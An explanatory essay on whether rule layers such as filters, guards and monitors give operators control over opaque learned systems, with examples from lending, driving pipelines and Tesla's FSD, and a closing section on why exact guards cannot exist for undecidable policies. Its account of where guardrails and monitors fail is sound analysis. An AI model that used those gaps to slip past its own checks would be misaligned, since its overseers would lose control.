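# Black-box machine learning and whether rules placed around it give operators control

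## Why are learned modules and pipelines hard to inspect?

Machine learning is a way of programming computers by example. Engineers collect many examples of a task, choose a calculation with adjustable numbers, and run a training procedure that changes the numbers until the calculation reproduces the examples well. The resulting component can recognise pedestrians, score loan applications, transcribe speech or write text. Engineers call it a black box because anyone with access can see what goes in and what comes out, but nobody can tell from the numbers inside why it produced a given output. Most products contain several of these modules, joined into a pipeline in which each module's output becomes the next one's input. In a car, for example, a module that estimates distances may feed one that finds pedestrians, which feeds one that plans the path.

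The operators of such systems, meaning the companies and agencies that run them, have to answer for what the systems do. Many therefore add a rule layer, a set of explicit conditions outside the learned part that block, change or replace its inputs, outputs or actions. For example, a bank might cap every loan whatever score the model gives, and a chatbot company might filter out replies on certain subjects. These rules are attractive because people can read them. Whether the rules control the learned module is harder to determine, and depends a good deal on what exactly people don't know about that module.

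### Written code and fitted numbers

Suppose a bank refuses any applicant whose debts exceed 40 per cent of a year's income. In ordinary code, this rule takes one line. When an applicant with an income of 30,000 and debts of 20,000 asks why the bank turned her down, a clerk can point to that line. If the bank later finds the limit too strict, it can change 40 to 70. Before making the change, it can work out that she will pass, at 67 per cent, and that an applicant at 80 per cent will still fail.

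Now suppose the bank trains a very small neural network on its past loans instead. Let x be income and y debts, both in tens of thousands. After training, the network might compute the following (the numbers are invented):

```
a = max(0, 0.9y − 0.4x + 0.1)
b = max(0, 0.5x − 0.7y − 0.6)
score = 1.3a − 0.8b + 0.2
```

The bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. For the same applicant, x is 3 and y is 2, so a comes to 0.7, b to 0, and the score to 1.11. She fails again, but this time the clerk can't point to a line of code that gives the reason. The code only multiplies, adds, and replaces negative values with zero, and it would be the same if the network graded fruit. The lending policy is entirely in the network's nine fitted numbers, called parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to a provision of the policy.

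Correcting the network is even harder, because changing one number to alter one decision moves the boundary for every applicant. An engineer who wants this applicant to pass can lower the 0.9 to 0.65, which brings her score down to 0.46. But the same change lowers the score of another applicant, with an income of 10,000 and debts of 8,000, from 0.75 to 0.49, so he passes too, with debts at 80 per cent of his income.

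With nine parameters, a person could still trace the whole boundary by hand, but large networks have billions of parameters. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Zednik (2019) distinguishes machine learning from ordinary programming by what the developers decide. They choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training data, but not the final parameter values, so they only partly determine how the network solves its problem. This is also part of the method's appeal, because training can find solutions that no programmer would have thought of.

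Zednik thinks that knowing a learned model's parameters is not enough to explain what it does, and the reasons seem good. Developers usually have the complete list of values and are often the first to ask for an explanation anyway. The effect of each value depends on many others. Deep networks have also turned out to form internal representations of abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual parameters, so someone who memorised the list would still have the wrong kind of knowledge.

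Translating the network back into ordinary code would not help much either. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers on the cost of maintaining learned systems, points out that engineers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour in software logic without relying on data. For example, they train a pedestrian detector because they cannot write down what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. A learned module therefore comes with test scores and examples of what it should do, but no specification that a reader could check it against.

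### Opaque to whom, and for what purpose

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or state doesn't disclose how its system works. The second is a lack of technical literacy in the person inspecting the system. The third is the scale and form of the learned function, which make it opaque even to experts with full access. Later writers still start from these distinctions, including the philosophers of science Doboszewski and Elder (2026) in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*.

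The distinction matters because a remedy for one source of opacity may not work on another. A court order or a contract clause ends secrecy, and a hired expert makes up for technical illiteracy, but neither helps with a function that has more interacting parts than a person can follow. The sources can also occur separately. Doboszewski and Elder cite COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as a black box because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that its complexity alone would not make it one. An operator that rents a language model from another firm is likely to face all three sources. It cannot see the parameters, may employ nobody who could make sense of them, and would learn little from seeing them.

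Opacity is also relative to a person. The philosopher Paul Humphreys defines a system as opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the things the person could cite to explain what the system does, and uses a loan-scoring system to show how they vary from person to person. The system can be clear enough for a bank teller, who needs to know which data to type in and which output to pass on to the back office, but opaque to software engineers and a regulator. The engineers need to find the internal variables that carry an input to an output and to intervene on them. The regulator needs to know whether the system discriminates or breaks privacy law.

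It is better to treat opacity as a lack of the knowledge that a particular person needs to understand, predict or correct the system. Asking whether anyone can understand a module is too coarse, because different people need different knowledge. An operator who writes rules mostly needs to predict and correct the system, so they have to know which inputs will lead to outputs they want to forbid and what else will change when they intervene. Telling a refused applicant "your debts were too high for your income" would satisfy the applicant, but it hardly helps the bank predict its next thousand decisions.

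Doboszewski and Elder record another distinction from the recent literature, between not knowing how a network learns and not knowing what it has learned. For example, a bank's engineer may understand the training algorithm in full but not know that the trained network uses home address as a proxy for something the bank may not lawfully consider. Someone else may discover this through testing without knowing how training led to it. Not knowing what the network has learned is more damaging for an operator, who can't write a rule against a pattern that nobody has noticed.

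Some philosophers doubt that this opacity should worry people as much as it does. Scientists trusted microscopes on their record, without first understanding how they worked. According to a view called computational reliabilism, researchers may likewise believe an algorithm's results without looking inside it, if it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Doboszewski and Elder defend a version of this view for black hole imaging, where learned methods might speed up the analysis of radio-telescope data. But they argue that astronomers should trust the opaque methods only where other methods provide independent checks on the results.

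That condition is reasonable, but many operators cannot meet it. A bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid, so it cannot tell which refusals were mistakes. A car has no second instrument to check the first against, and only a fraction of a second to act. Reliability "most of the time" is also a fact about a long run of cases, whereas operators tend to write rules for the rare case in which a reliable module does something intolerable. The argument shows that an operator can have good reason to rely on a module it does not understand, but it gives the operator no way to predict where the module will fail.

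In the black-hole case, most of the problems Doboszewski and Elder find come from simulations of hot plasma near the black hole rather than the learned methods themselves. The simulations are opaque and biased, and these flaws carry over into the methods that depend on them. A module can therefore be as good as its makers say and still pass on a fault from an earlier step.

### When no single module is to blame

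When a pipeline produces a bad result, its designers want to know which module to repair. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied a system that captioned photographs in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), and found that there may be no answer. The system had three modules. A visual detector chose words from a 1,000-word vocabulary to describe the picture and gave each word a score. A language model then used the words, without access to the picture, to write the 500 most likely captions. Finally, a reranker compared captions with the picture and selected one.

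A captioning system described a blender in a photograph that contained none. Its detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57, its language model had built an implausible sentence around the word, and its reranker had selected that sentence despite the low score. Every module contributed to the error, but the caption alone doesn't show how much each one contributed.

The researchers got around this by having people simulate better modules. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, corrected one module's output by hand. The researchers then ran the rest of the pipeline on the corrected output and had workers judge the final captions. They did this for 1,000 randomly chosen images, first without corrections and then with various combinations of them.

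| What the workers corrected | Images with a satisfactory caption |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three modules | 86.9% |

Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the detector, which the system's designers had assumed was the part to work on. The third line of the table is odd: when the activities in the word lists were corrected by hand, the pipeline produced slightly fewer good captions than with the detector's own flawed lists. The difference of seven images in a thousand could easily be chance, but the lack of any gain still needs explaining. Correcting objects and activities together also produced fewer good captions than correcting objects alone.

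Nushi and colleagues trace the effect to the language model, which often could not form a sensible sentence from the right activities. One result was "A woman holding an office". For an image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly added "computer" to its list. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a bear in glasses and the new caption described a person.

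Single models that handle pictures and text together now do most image captioning, so these percentages describe older systems. A more lasting limit, which the researchers state, is that the method works only where the modules have clear boundaries and people can read what passes between them. A worker can correct a list of words, but nobody can correct by hand the several hundred numbers that one network passes to another. Even with readable outputs, the complete set of corrections cost $1,850 for a thousand images and three modules.

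### Why an improvement can make things worse

Good software engineering keeps modules separate so that a programmer can improve one without disturbing the rest. Learned modules lack this separation, a problem that Sculley and colleagues call entanglement and summarize as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training sets the weights on a model's inputs jointly, so if the typical values of one input shift, the best weights for all the others may shift too. Adding or removing an input has similar effects, as does changing the training settings or the choice of data.

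Their most instructive case is an input signal that has always been slightly wrong. A model that uses the signal has probably fitted itself to the error during training, so correcting the signal without notice has sudden consequences.

A distance module reads 20 per cent short, so it reports an obstacle 50 metres away as 40 metres away. Engineers train a braking module on these reports together with recordings of human drivers who, at a certain speed, began to brake 50 metres before an obstacle. The braking module learns to brake at that speed when the reported distance is 40 metres. The car needs 45 metres to stop, so it stops with 5 metres to spare. Because the two errors cancel, nobody has a reason to notice either of them.

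Then the team responsible for distances repairs its module. It now reports 50 metres when the obstacle is 50 metres away, and it does better than before on every distance test. The braking module still brakes only when the reported distance falls to 40 metres, which now happens when the obstacle really is 40 metres away. The car needs 45 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle. Someone examining the distance module alone would see only an improvement, and the braking module has not changed.

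Sculley and colleagues describe two habits that make such accidents more likely. The first is the correction cascade, in which a team that needs a model for a slightly different task trains a small model to correct an existing model's output instead of training a new one. Another team then trains a model to correct that one. Each model depends on the faults of the one it corrects, until improving any of them makes the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock. The second habit is using a model's output from a log or shared file without telling the model's owners, who then cannot know what their next update will break.

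A hand-written rule can also depend on another module's output. The rule "Brake hard whenever the reported distance falls below 40 metres" is easy to read, but it would have gone wrong on the same day as the braking module. These observations in *Hidden Technical Debt* come from engineering experience at Google, and the paper does not measure how often such failures happen.

Retraining the braking module on the corrected distances would fix the braking example, but *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that retraining does not always work. In what the paper calls a self-defeating improvement, engineers replace an upstream module v with a new version v′ that has a lower error on v's own test, then retrain every downstream module on the new outputs. At least one downstream module w still ends up with a higher error on its own test than it had before.

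To find out how this can happen, they split the error of the downstream module, measured against the best that any module could do, into three parts that add up to the total:

- The upstream error is the loss that remains even for an ideal downstream module, because the upstream output has thrown away or distorted something it needed. A module that gets better at telling cats from dogs may come to represent all dogs alike, and a module downstream that sorts dogs by breed then has less to work with.
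- The approximation error arises when the ideal downstream module is of a kind that the engineers' chosen design cannot express. If the design allows only a straight line between two classes, and the more accurate upstream output calls for a curve, the result gets worse.
- The estimation error arises when the design could express the best module but training does not find it, for instance because the more accurate output needs a more complicated boundary and there are too few examples to fit one.

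A better v can raise any of the three. With two upstream modules, the downstream module may also rely on their errors running in opposite directions, a pattern that repairing one of them destroys. Or the repaired module's outputs may come to match the other's entirely, so that the downstream module loses the second source of information it had relied on.

Wu and colleagues then built a system like one a self-driving car might use and tested it on KITTI, a standard collection of driving scenes. One module compared the images from two cameras and estimated how far each point shifts between them. Near points shift more than far ones, so distance can be calculated from the shift. Fixed code turned the estimates into a three-dimensional cloud of points. Two more modules, the detectors, searched the cloud, one for cars and one for pedestrians, and the team tried two published designs for each.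 They compared an old distance module, trained to minimise errors in distance, with a new one, trained to minimise errors in the shift. The new module's average error in shift was 1.21, compared with 1.28 for the old one. The table gives the retrained detectors' average precision in three dimensions, a score out of 100 that rewards finding the objects and penalises false alarms.

| Detector and design | Old distance module | New distance module | Perfect distances |
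|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four scores fell after the improvement, and all four fell on a second measure, which scores positions seen from above. The losses for cars are only about a point, but they appear with both designs and on both measures. The loss of almost seven points for pedestrians with Point-RCNN is harder to dismiss. The last column shows that perfect distances would have greatly improved every detector's scores. A better distance module is therefore still worth having, but individual improvements to it can make detection worse.

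The likely causes differ between the two kinds of detector. The new distance module was more accurate for nearby objects and less accurate for distant ones, and most cars in the scenes are far away. The module had arguably improved only on a measure that suited its own training, but a team responsible for one module and one test will usually have a measure like that.

The pedestrian detectors did not improve, even though the researchers scored them only on people within 20 metres, where the new module was better. Training had also included distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier, and this seems to have harmed what the detectors learned about near ones. When the researchers left distant pedestrians out of training, both detector designs scored higher with the new distance module than with the old one. Point-RCNN scored 34.20 with the new module and 30.53 with the old, but this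 was still no better than the original system's 34.42. To find this repair, the researchers had to diagnose the whole pipeline, and they were able to retrain every part of it.

A more recent case suggests that testing changes one at a time is no protection either. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects faked medical images and revises itself while in use, admitting or rejecting proposed changes over repeated rounds. In one configuration, the tenth round admitted seven changes together, each safe on its own. The batch reversed the balance between the system's two kinds of error, so that it now recognised 94 per cent of the real images but only 72 per cent of the fakes. Ten further rounds did not undo the damage. This was one run of one system, out of 49 runs in the study. But any seven changes can combine in 120 ways that involve two or more of them, and tests of each change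 alone cover none of these.

Engineers have ways to contain the problem. Sculley and colleagues suggest freezing a copy of an upstream module's output for dependent modules to use until somebody has vetted the new version, though this means using stale data and maintaining several versions. Wu and colleagues suggest constraining the form of a module's output, for example by calibrating its scores, so that an update disrupts dependent modules less.

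The more radical answer is to train all the modules together, using the error in the final output to correct each one. This is often impossible because some modules belong to a cloud provider and the operator cannot alter them, some use techniques that block the error signal, and a single upstream module may serve thousands of others with conflicting requirements. Developers of end-to-end driving models avoid these obstacles by training one network from the camera image to the car's motion. This removes the mismatches between modules, but it also removes the intermediate outputs that a person could have read.

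## What is a rule layer, and when does it give control?

An operator who cannot repair a learned module can still use a rule layer to decide what goes into it and what happens to its output.

### Where a rule can sit and what it can do

The bank that trains a model on its past loans can place a rule before the model. This rule might return every application that states no income, or delete home addresses so that the model never receives them. A rule after the model, called a guard, checks the result before anyone uses it. For example, the bank might cap every loan at 50,000 whatever the model recommends. If the software also pays out the money, the bank can add a monitor, a rule that checks actions just before they happen and can stop them, such as by holding any transfer to an account less than a day old. Finally, the bank can keep its old one-line rule about debts as a fallback for when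 the model fails to answer.

SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, a design guide for engineers, adds limits on how the system runs: a maximum number of retries, a time limit on every model call, and a circuit breaker that stops calls when too many fail.

A rule layer has gaps wherever it is placed. Deleting addresses does not stop a model from inferring them from other data, such as the branch where the applicant banks. A cap on the size of each loan does not stop an applicant from taking out five. A monitor on payments could catch this, but only if it keeps a record of earlier payments. A fallback helps only when there is some sign that the model has failed, and there is no such sign when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

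When a rule applies, the software can block the output, alter it, replace it, or refer the case to a person. If the model recommends a loan of 60,000, the bank could reject the recommendation, cut it to 50,000, offer a standard loan instead, or pass the file to a loan officer. A car has fewer options. Software that blocks a steering command on a motorway has to send another in its place, because the car keeps moving, and there is no time to ask anyone. Altering a command can also be dangerous. Suppose the driving module outputs a command to speed up and pull in ahead of a lorry. If a speed rule removes the acceleration but leaves the lane change, the car pulls in too close to the lorry, a manoeuvre that was neither in the module's output nor intended by the rule's author.

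SE-ML recommends several independent checks, so that all of them must fail before harm results. The benefit depends heavily on the checks being independent. If two filters each miss 10 per cent of forbidden replies, and their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent get past both. If both filters miss the same replies because engineers trained them on the same examples, 10 per cent still get through.

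### Enforced rules and instructions

Many rules for language models are sentences addressed to the model. A company might write "never recommend a dose of medicine" into the instructions that accompany every conversation. Anyone can read this sentence, and it will usually change what the model writes, but it is not part of a rule layer. It is another input, and whether the model complies depends on the same fitted numbers as everything else it produces. A program that withholds any reply containing the name of a drug followed by a quantity is part of a rule layer, because it checks every reply whether or not the model complied.

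One can tell an enforced rule from an instruction by imagining the worst output the module could produce. An enforced rule still applies to that output, whereas an instruction has already failed. SE-ML likewise reserves the word "guardrail" for mechanisms "separate from the model itself".

Enforcement alone does not guarantee control, because many enforced rules rely on a second learned model. For example, a company that cannot list every way of recommending a dose may train a classifier to label replies as medical advice. Ordinary software then blocks every reply with that label, but the classifier may mislabel a reply.

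### Four tests of control

Whether a rule lets an operator decide what the system does depends on four questions:

- **Can the software reliably establish the trigger condition?** This is the fact that must hold for the rule to apply. "Debts exceed 40 per cent of income" is simple arithmetic once the bank has the right figures. "The applicant is borrowing under pressure from a relative" is not.
- **Does the rule bind every relevant output?** A filter on a chatbot's replies has no effect on the emails that the same model sends.
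- **Can the operator foresee the effect of changing the rule?** The bank could do so for its written debt limit, but not for its network's parameters.
- **Can someone notice a failure and correct it?** This takes records that reveal the failure, a person with the time and authority to act, and a correction that arrives soon enough to matter.

A rule can do well on some of these and badly on others. Software can check exactly whether the cap on each loan is triggered, and anyone can predict its effect, but an applicant can get around it by splitting a loan. The rule "Refuse everyone who will default" covers all applicants, but nobody can check its trigger until years later. Both rules appear to give control if a person reads only their text.

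### Measuring what a rule changes

An operator can also measure a rule's effect by comparing the system with the rule on and off, keeping everything else the same. In each case, the operator counts violations, which are forbidden outputs that get through, and false positives, which are permitted outputs that the rule blocks.

Suppose a bank forbids its chatbot to recommend particular shares. The bank collects the chatbot's replies to 10,000 questions and has people check them, and 200 turn out to recommend shares. It then puts the same replies through a filter. (The numbers are invented.)

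| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden replies that reach customers | 200 | 20 |
| Permitted replies that the filter blocks | 0 | 490 |

The filter stops 90 per cent of the violations and blocks only 5 per cent of the permitted replies. But 490 of the 670 blocked replies were harmless, so the bank loses 2.7 of them for every violation it prevents.

The number of permitted replies blocked for each violation stopped depends on the model as well as the filter. If a better model breaks the rule only 20 times in 10,000 replies, the same filter stops 18 violations and blocks 499 permitted replies, or almost 28 for each violation stopped. The bank then has much less reason to keep the filter.

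The example also shows why everything else must stay the same. If the bank had installed the better model and the filter in the same week, violations would have fallen from 200 to 2. Someone comparing the weeks before and after would have credited the filter with preventing 198 violations, when it had prevented 18.

Running the same replies through the filter twice works only if the filter does not affect what happens next, and it often does. A customer who gets no answer asks again in other words, and a car that brakes because of a rule meets different traffic from one that doesn't. In such cases, the operator has to assign whole conversations or trips at random to run with or without the rule, and compare the totals.

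Without random assignment, the comparison can mislead even with a very large sample. Tesla's *Article 39* collects evidence for the company's application to offer its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in Europe. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. In its North American figures for 2025, cars using FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles. Teslas that people drove themselves, with safety features such as automatic emergency braking, had 12,668 in 24.99 billion miles. The rate with FSD was 61 per cent lower.

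However, 63 per cent of the FSD miles were on highways, where collisions are rarest, compared with 46 per cent of the manual miles. Tesla therefore compares the road types separately. Applying FSD's collision rate on each type of road to the manual drivers' mix of roads reduces the difference to 48 per cent. Tesla also warns that the figures do not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, any of which may influence when drivers switch FSD on. Since a person supervises the software, the figures measure the driver and the software together.

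### Tracking and tracing

The four tests overlap with a philosophical theory of control that came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Many states and campaigners agreed that such weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", but had no detailed account of what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from a theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a phobia of open spaces may stay indoors even though he sees that he ought to go out and help a stranger. He doesn't control this behaviour in the relevant sense, although his own mind causes it.

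The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to vary with people's relevant moral reasons and with the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain the factual part with conditionals from the philosopher Robert Nozick. For example, a system would report children at a target if they were present, and would not if they were absent. A system can have a good record without meeting these conditionals. One classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

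The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what its use may cause. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody meets both requirements. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that moral decisions belong to the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

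Tracking corresponds roughly to having a reliable trigger and binding every output, and tracing to foresight and correction. The match is only rough partly because tracking and tracing are such general conditions. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a later attempt to make them usable in design, describes them as high-level requirements and says there is still no general way to translate them into properties of a system.

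In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, a system is under meaningful human control if it sufficiently tracks the reasons of some relevant people, who may be its designers or legislators and need not include its operator. A bank that rents a language model might therefore have very little control over it, even though the model is under its developer's meaningful human control. The four tests would detect the bank's lack of control because they apply to a particular rule and a particular operator.

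The theory does, however, raise the question of whose reasons should count, which the tests leave out. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla drivers, distinguishes operational reasons such as steering, tactical ones such as overtaking, strategic ones such as getting home, and moral ones such as respecting regulations. A car can serve one kind at the expense of another. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that a system may respond perfectly to the reasons closest to an action but fail to respond to more distant ones.

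### The rolling stop

Tesla once programmed a conflict of this kind into its cars. In October 2020 it sent a software release to a limited group of drivers who were testing FSD. The release allowed their cars to pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, without stopping. Tesla later listed the conditions for this "rolling stop" in a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), all seven had to hold:

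- The driver had enabled the function in the car's settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

If any condition failed, the car would come to a complete stop. Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function, and on 20 January it decided to recall 53,822 cars. None of them had to visit a garage, because Tesla planned to switch the function off with a single over-the-air release, starting in early February. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the function.

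This is about as much control as an operator can have over one behaviour. Anyone who reads the seven conditions can work out when a car should roll through a junction and how fast. Tesla could predict the effect of removing the permission and apply the change to every affected car. Nobody had to investigate why the cars were rolling through stop signs, because Tesla had written the code that allowed it.

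The weak point is the trigger. Software can read a setting or a speedometer, but three of the conditions depend on how the car's cameras and recognition software interpret the scene. In Tesla's wording, the function required that the software *detect* no pedestrians, which is also true when a pedestrian is there and the software misses them. Visibility is no easier to establish. In 2026 NHTSA upgraded an investigation into the part of FSD that should warn drivers of fog, glare and similar conditions. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the agency had evidence that this part can fail to detect them. The investigation concerns later software, but the condition to be detected is much the same.

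The function was also available for fifteen months before Tesla decided to withdraw it. According to the filing, 100 per cent of the cars had the defect, because Tesla had deliberately programmed it. The function suited drivers who had a tactical reason not to stop at an empty junction, but it disregarded traffic law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a self-driving car should always be able to comply with all the traffic rules set by the public authority. But they also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it pursues wrong goals. The rolling stop seems to fit that description, since a rule layer can give an operator control that the operator uses badly.

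### Tesla without the written rules

Tesla has since replaced most of its hand-written driving code with an end-to-end model. It did so for city driving earlier in 2024 and for the rest at the end of September that year, according to Fortune (2025). During a demonstration drive in August 2023, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said that version 11 of the driving software had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had "basically none of that", according to EVANNEX's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Test Drives FSD v12 in Livestream*. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, added that no line of code instructed the car to stop at a stop sign, InsideEVs reported. The model had learned to drive from videos of people driving.

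Elluswamy does not claim that this made the system easier to inspect. In a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, he said Tesla had preferred separate modules because they were "so much easier to debug". But the company found that "codifying human values was really difficult". One of his examples, reported by Teslarati, is a car that must decide whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A programmer who forbids the oncoming lane outright will need an exception for the puddle, then another for a fallen branch, and so on. Elluswamy also argues, in a post reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are ill-defined. For instance, if one module passes the next a list of objects and positions, it is hard to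 include whether an animal on the road is about to cross.

This argument is good where nobody can write down the right behaviour, but it is much weaker for stop signs, where the law already requires a complete stop. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that, in the same demonstration, Elluswamy and Musk discussed a finding that only 0.5 per cent of human drivers come to a complete stop at all stop signs. A model that copies ordinary drivers will therefore learn the rolling stop without anyone programming it. EVANNEX noted that the car failed to stop fully at one stop sign during that drive, and Vice reported that Musk had to intervene when it tried to run a red light. This was an unreleased version, so it is poor evidence of how current versions drive, but it illustrates how a behaviour that Tesla had disabled with one release can come back with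 no switch to turn it off.

To correct such a behaviour, Tesla has to change the training examples. Musk explained that if version 12 makes a bad decision in some situation, the company gives the network more video of good drivers in that situation (Tesla Oracle, 2023). Tesla took a similar approach earlier, when its software had trouble recognising stop signs partly covered by leaves. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how engineers trained a detector for half-hidden signs on the images they already had, then sent it to customers' cars with instructions to send back similar images. The cars returned tens of thousands of new examples, which the engineers used to retrain the recognition software.

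That method suited the problem because the cars could photograph plenty of half-hidden signs. Drivers who stop completely are much rarer, so Tesla has to select videos of them or record its own. Human labellers assess the videos, and the company trains only on those in which the driver "handled a situation well", according to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk posted as *Cars that learn from humans*. Trained operators have also driven almost two million miles in Europe to record what Tesla calls "Golden Manual" data.

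Operators can change a lot by retraining the model, but they can't predict most of the effects. Under the written conditions, lowering the old ceiling of 5.6 miles per hour would have affected only all-way stops. Adding videos of full stops changes parameters that also determine how the car behaves at give-way signs, in car parks and in slow queues. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement. Engineers can test the retrained model in all these places, but they cannot tell beforehand how many videos will be enough or what else will change.

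The loss affects regulators too. In *Article 39*, Tesla describes its learned model as incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" and asks for exemptions. One would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to match surrounding traffic. As with the rolling stop, the car would do what human drivers do even where a posted rule forbids it. For the rolling stop, Tesla could give NHTSA a ceiling and a list of conditions. For speeding, it offers a sample of 708 stretches of driving above the detected limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, the car stayed at or below the median speed of nearby traffic. A regulator can check a written ceiling by reading the code, but needs more driving data to check the 98 per cent figure.

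Such data can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Tesla reports about a million miles of FSD testing in Europe without a collision due to the software. At the collision rates for manually driven Teslas in Europe, about one collision would be expected over the same distance and mix of roads. A system no safer than an ordinary driver would therefore have had a good chance of completing the testing without a collision.

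In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after reports that FSD had run red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. The agency was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to the Xinhua story in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). We can't tell from these counts whether the end-to-end model breaks more traffic laws than the code it replaced, because they don't include a rate of violations per mile.

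An end-to-end model can still have rules around it. For example, if a cabin camera in a Tesla shows that the driver has stopped paying attention, the software issues escalating warnings and finally slows the car to a halt. End-to-end training also doesn't require a single undivided network. Understanding AI explains that Waymo trains its driving model end to end but keeps separate modules that its engineers can test one at a time. A company could also add a small program that stops the car at every stop line, whatever the model proposes. To detect the stop line, the program would have to rely on a map, which might be out of date, or on another learned detector.

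## Which rules can be enforced without error?

Software can always check correctly whether a loan exceeds 50,000, but no software can read an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it will ever delete a file. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a preprint from Santa Clara University, works out which rules software can enforce without error. Under its assumptions, this depends only on what the operator forbids, not on how good the guard is.

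### When an exact guard exists

Their model has a generator, a policy and a guard. The generator is a program that takes a prompt and some random choices and always returns a finite string of characters. The policy is the set of strings that the operator forbids. The guard blocks or passes each output, and its decision can depend on the prompt.

Amer and colleagues call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output. An exact guard must also pass every permitted output. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a guard can simply block everything or pass everything.

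If the generator can emit any finite string, given some prompt and some random choices, then an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always answers correctly whether the policy forbids a given string.

Half of the proof is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other half, suppose that someone already has an exact guard, and wants to know whether the policy forbids a certain string w:

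1. Run the generator on every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until it returns w. The search must end, because the generator can emit every string.
2. Give the guard w together with the prompt that produced it.
3. Read the verdict. Since the guard is exact, it blocks w if the policy forbids w, and passes it otherwise.

These steps are an algorithm that decides the policy. So if no such algorithm exists, no exact guard exists either, even if the guard is itself a language model.

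For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many errors. If a guard made only finitely many, an engineer could store those outputs with the right answers and have the guard check the list first. The patched guard would then decide the policy, which is impossible. A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones. Adding randomness doesn't help, because every randomised guard is wrong at least half the time on at least one output.

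If a policy forbids infinitely many strings, buyers also cannot have an algorithm that reads any guard's code and always determines correctly whether the guard is sound. They may still be able to prove that a particular guard is sound, which is easy for one that blocks everything.

### Phrases, sums and programs

A rule that bans a list of phrases is decidable. A simple scanner reads each reply once, one step per character, and finds every banned phrase with no false alarms. The scanner can also take some account of context. A bank could ban the word "guaranteed" unless "minimum" comes right after it, and the scanner would still enforce the rule without error.

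Rules about truth are harder to enforce, such as a policy that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and no true one. Single calculations such as 12 × 12 = 144 are easy to check, but arithmetic also includes statements about all numbers, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, implies that no machine can list all the true statements of arithmetic and no false ones. An algorithm that decided the policy could produce this list by checking one statement after another, so the policy is undecidable. An algorithm can decide the policy if the statements are restricted enough, for example to those that use addition but not multiplication.

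Operators are more likely to encounter this problem when a language model writes programs that other software runs. An operator may want to forbid any program that deletes customers' files. Amer and colleagues show that no exact guard exists for this policy, using Alan Turing's proof from the 1930s that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own text and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

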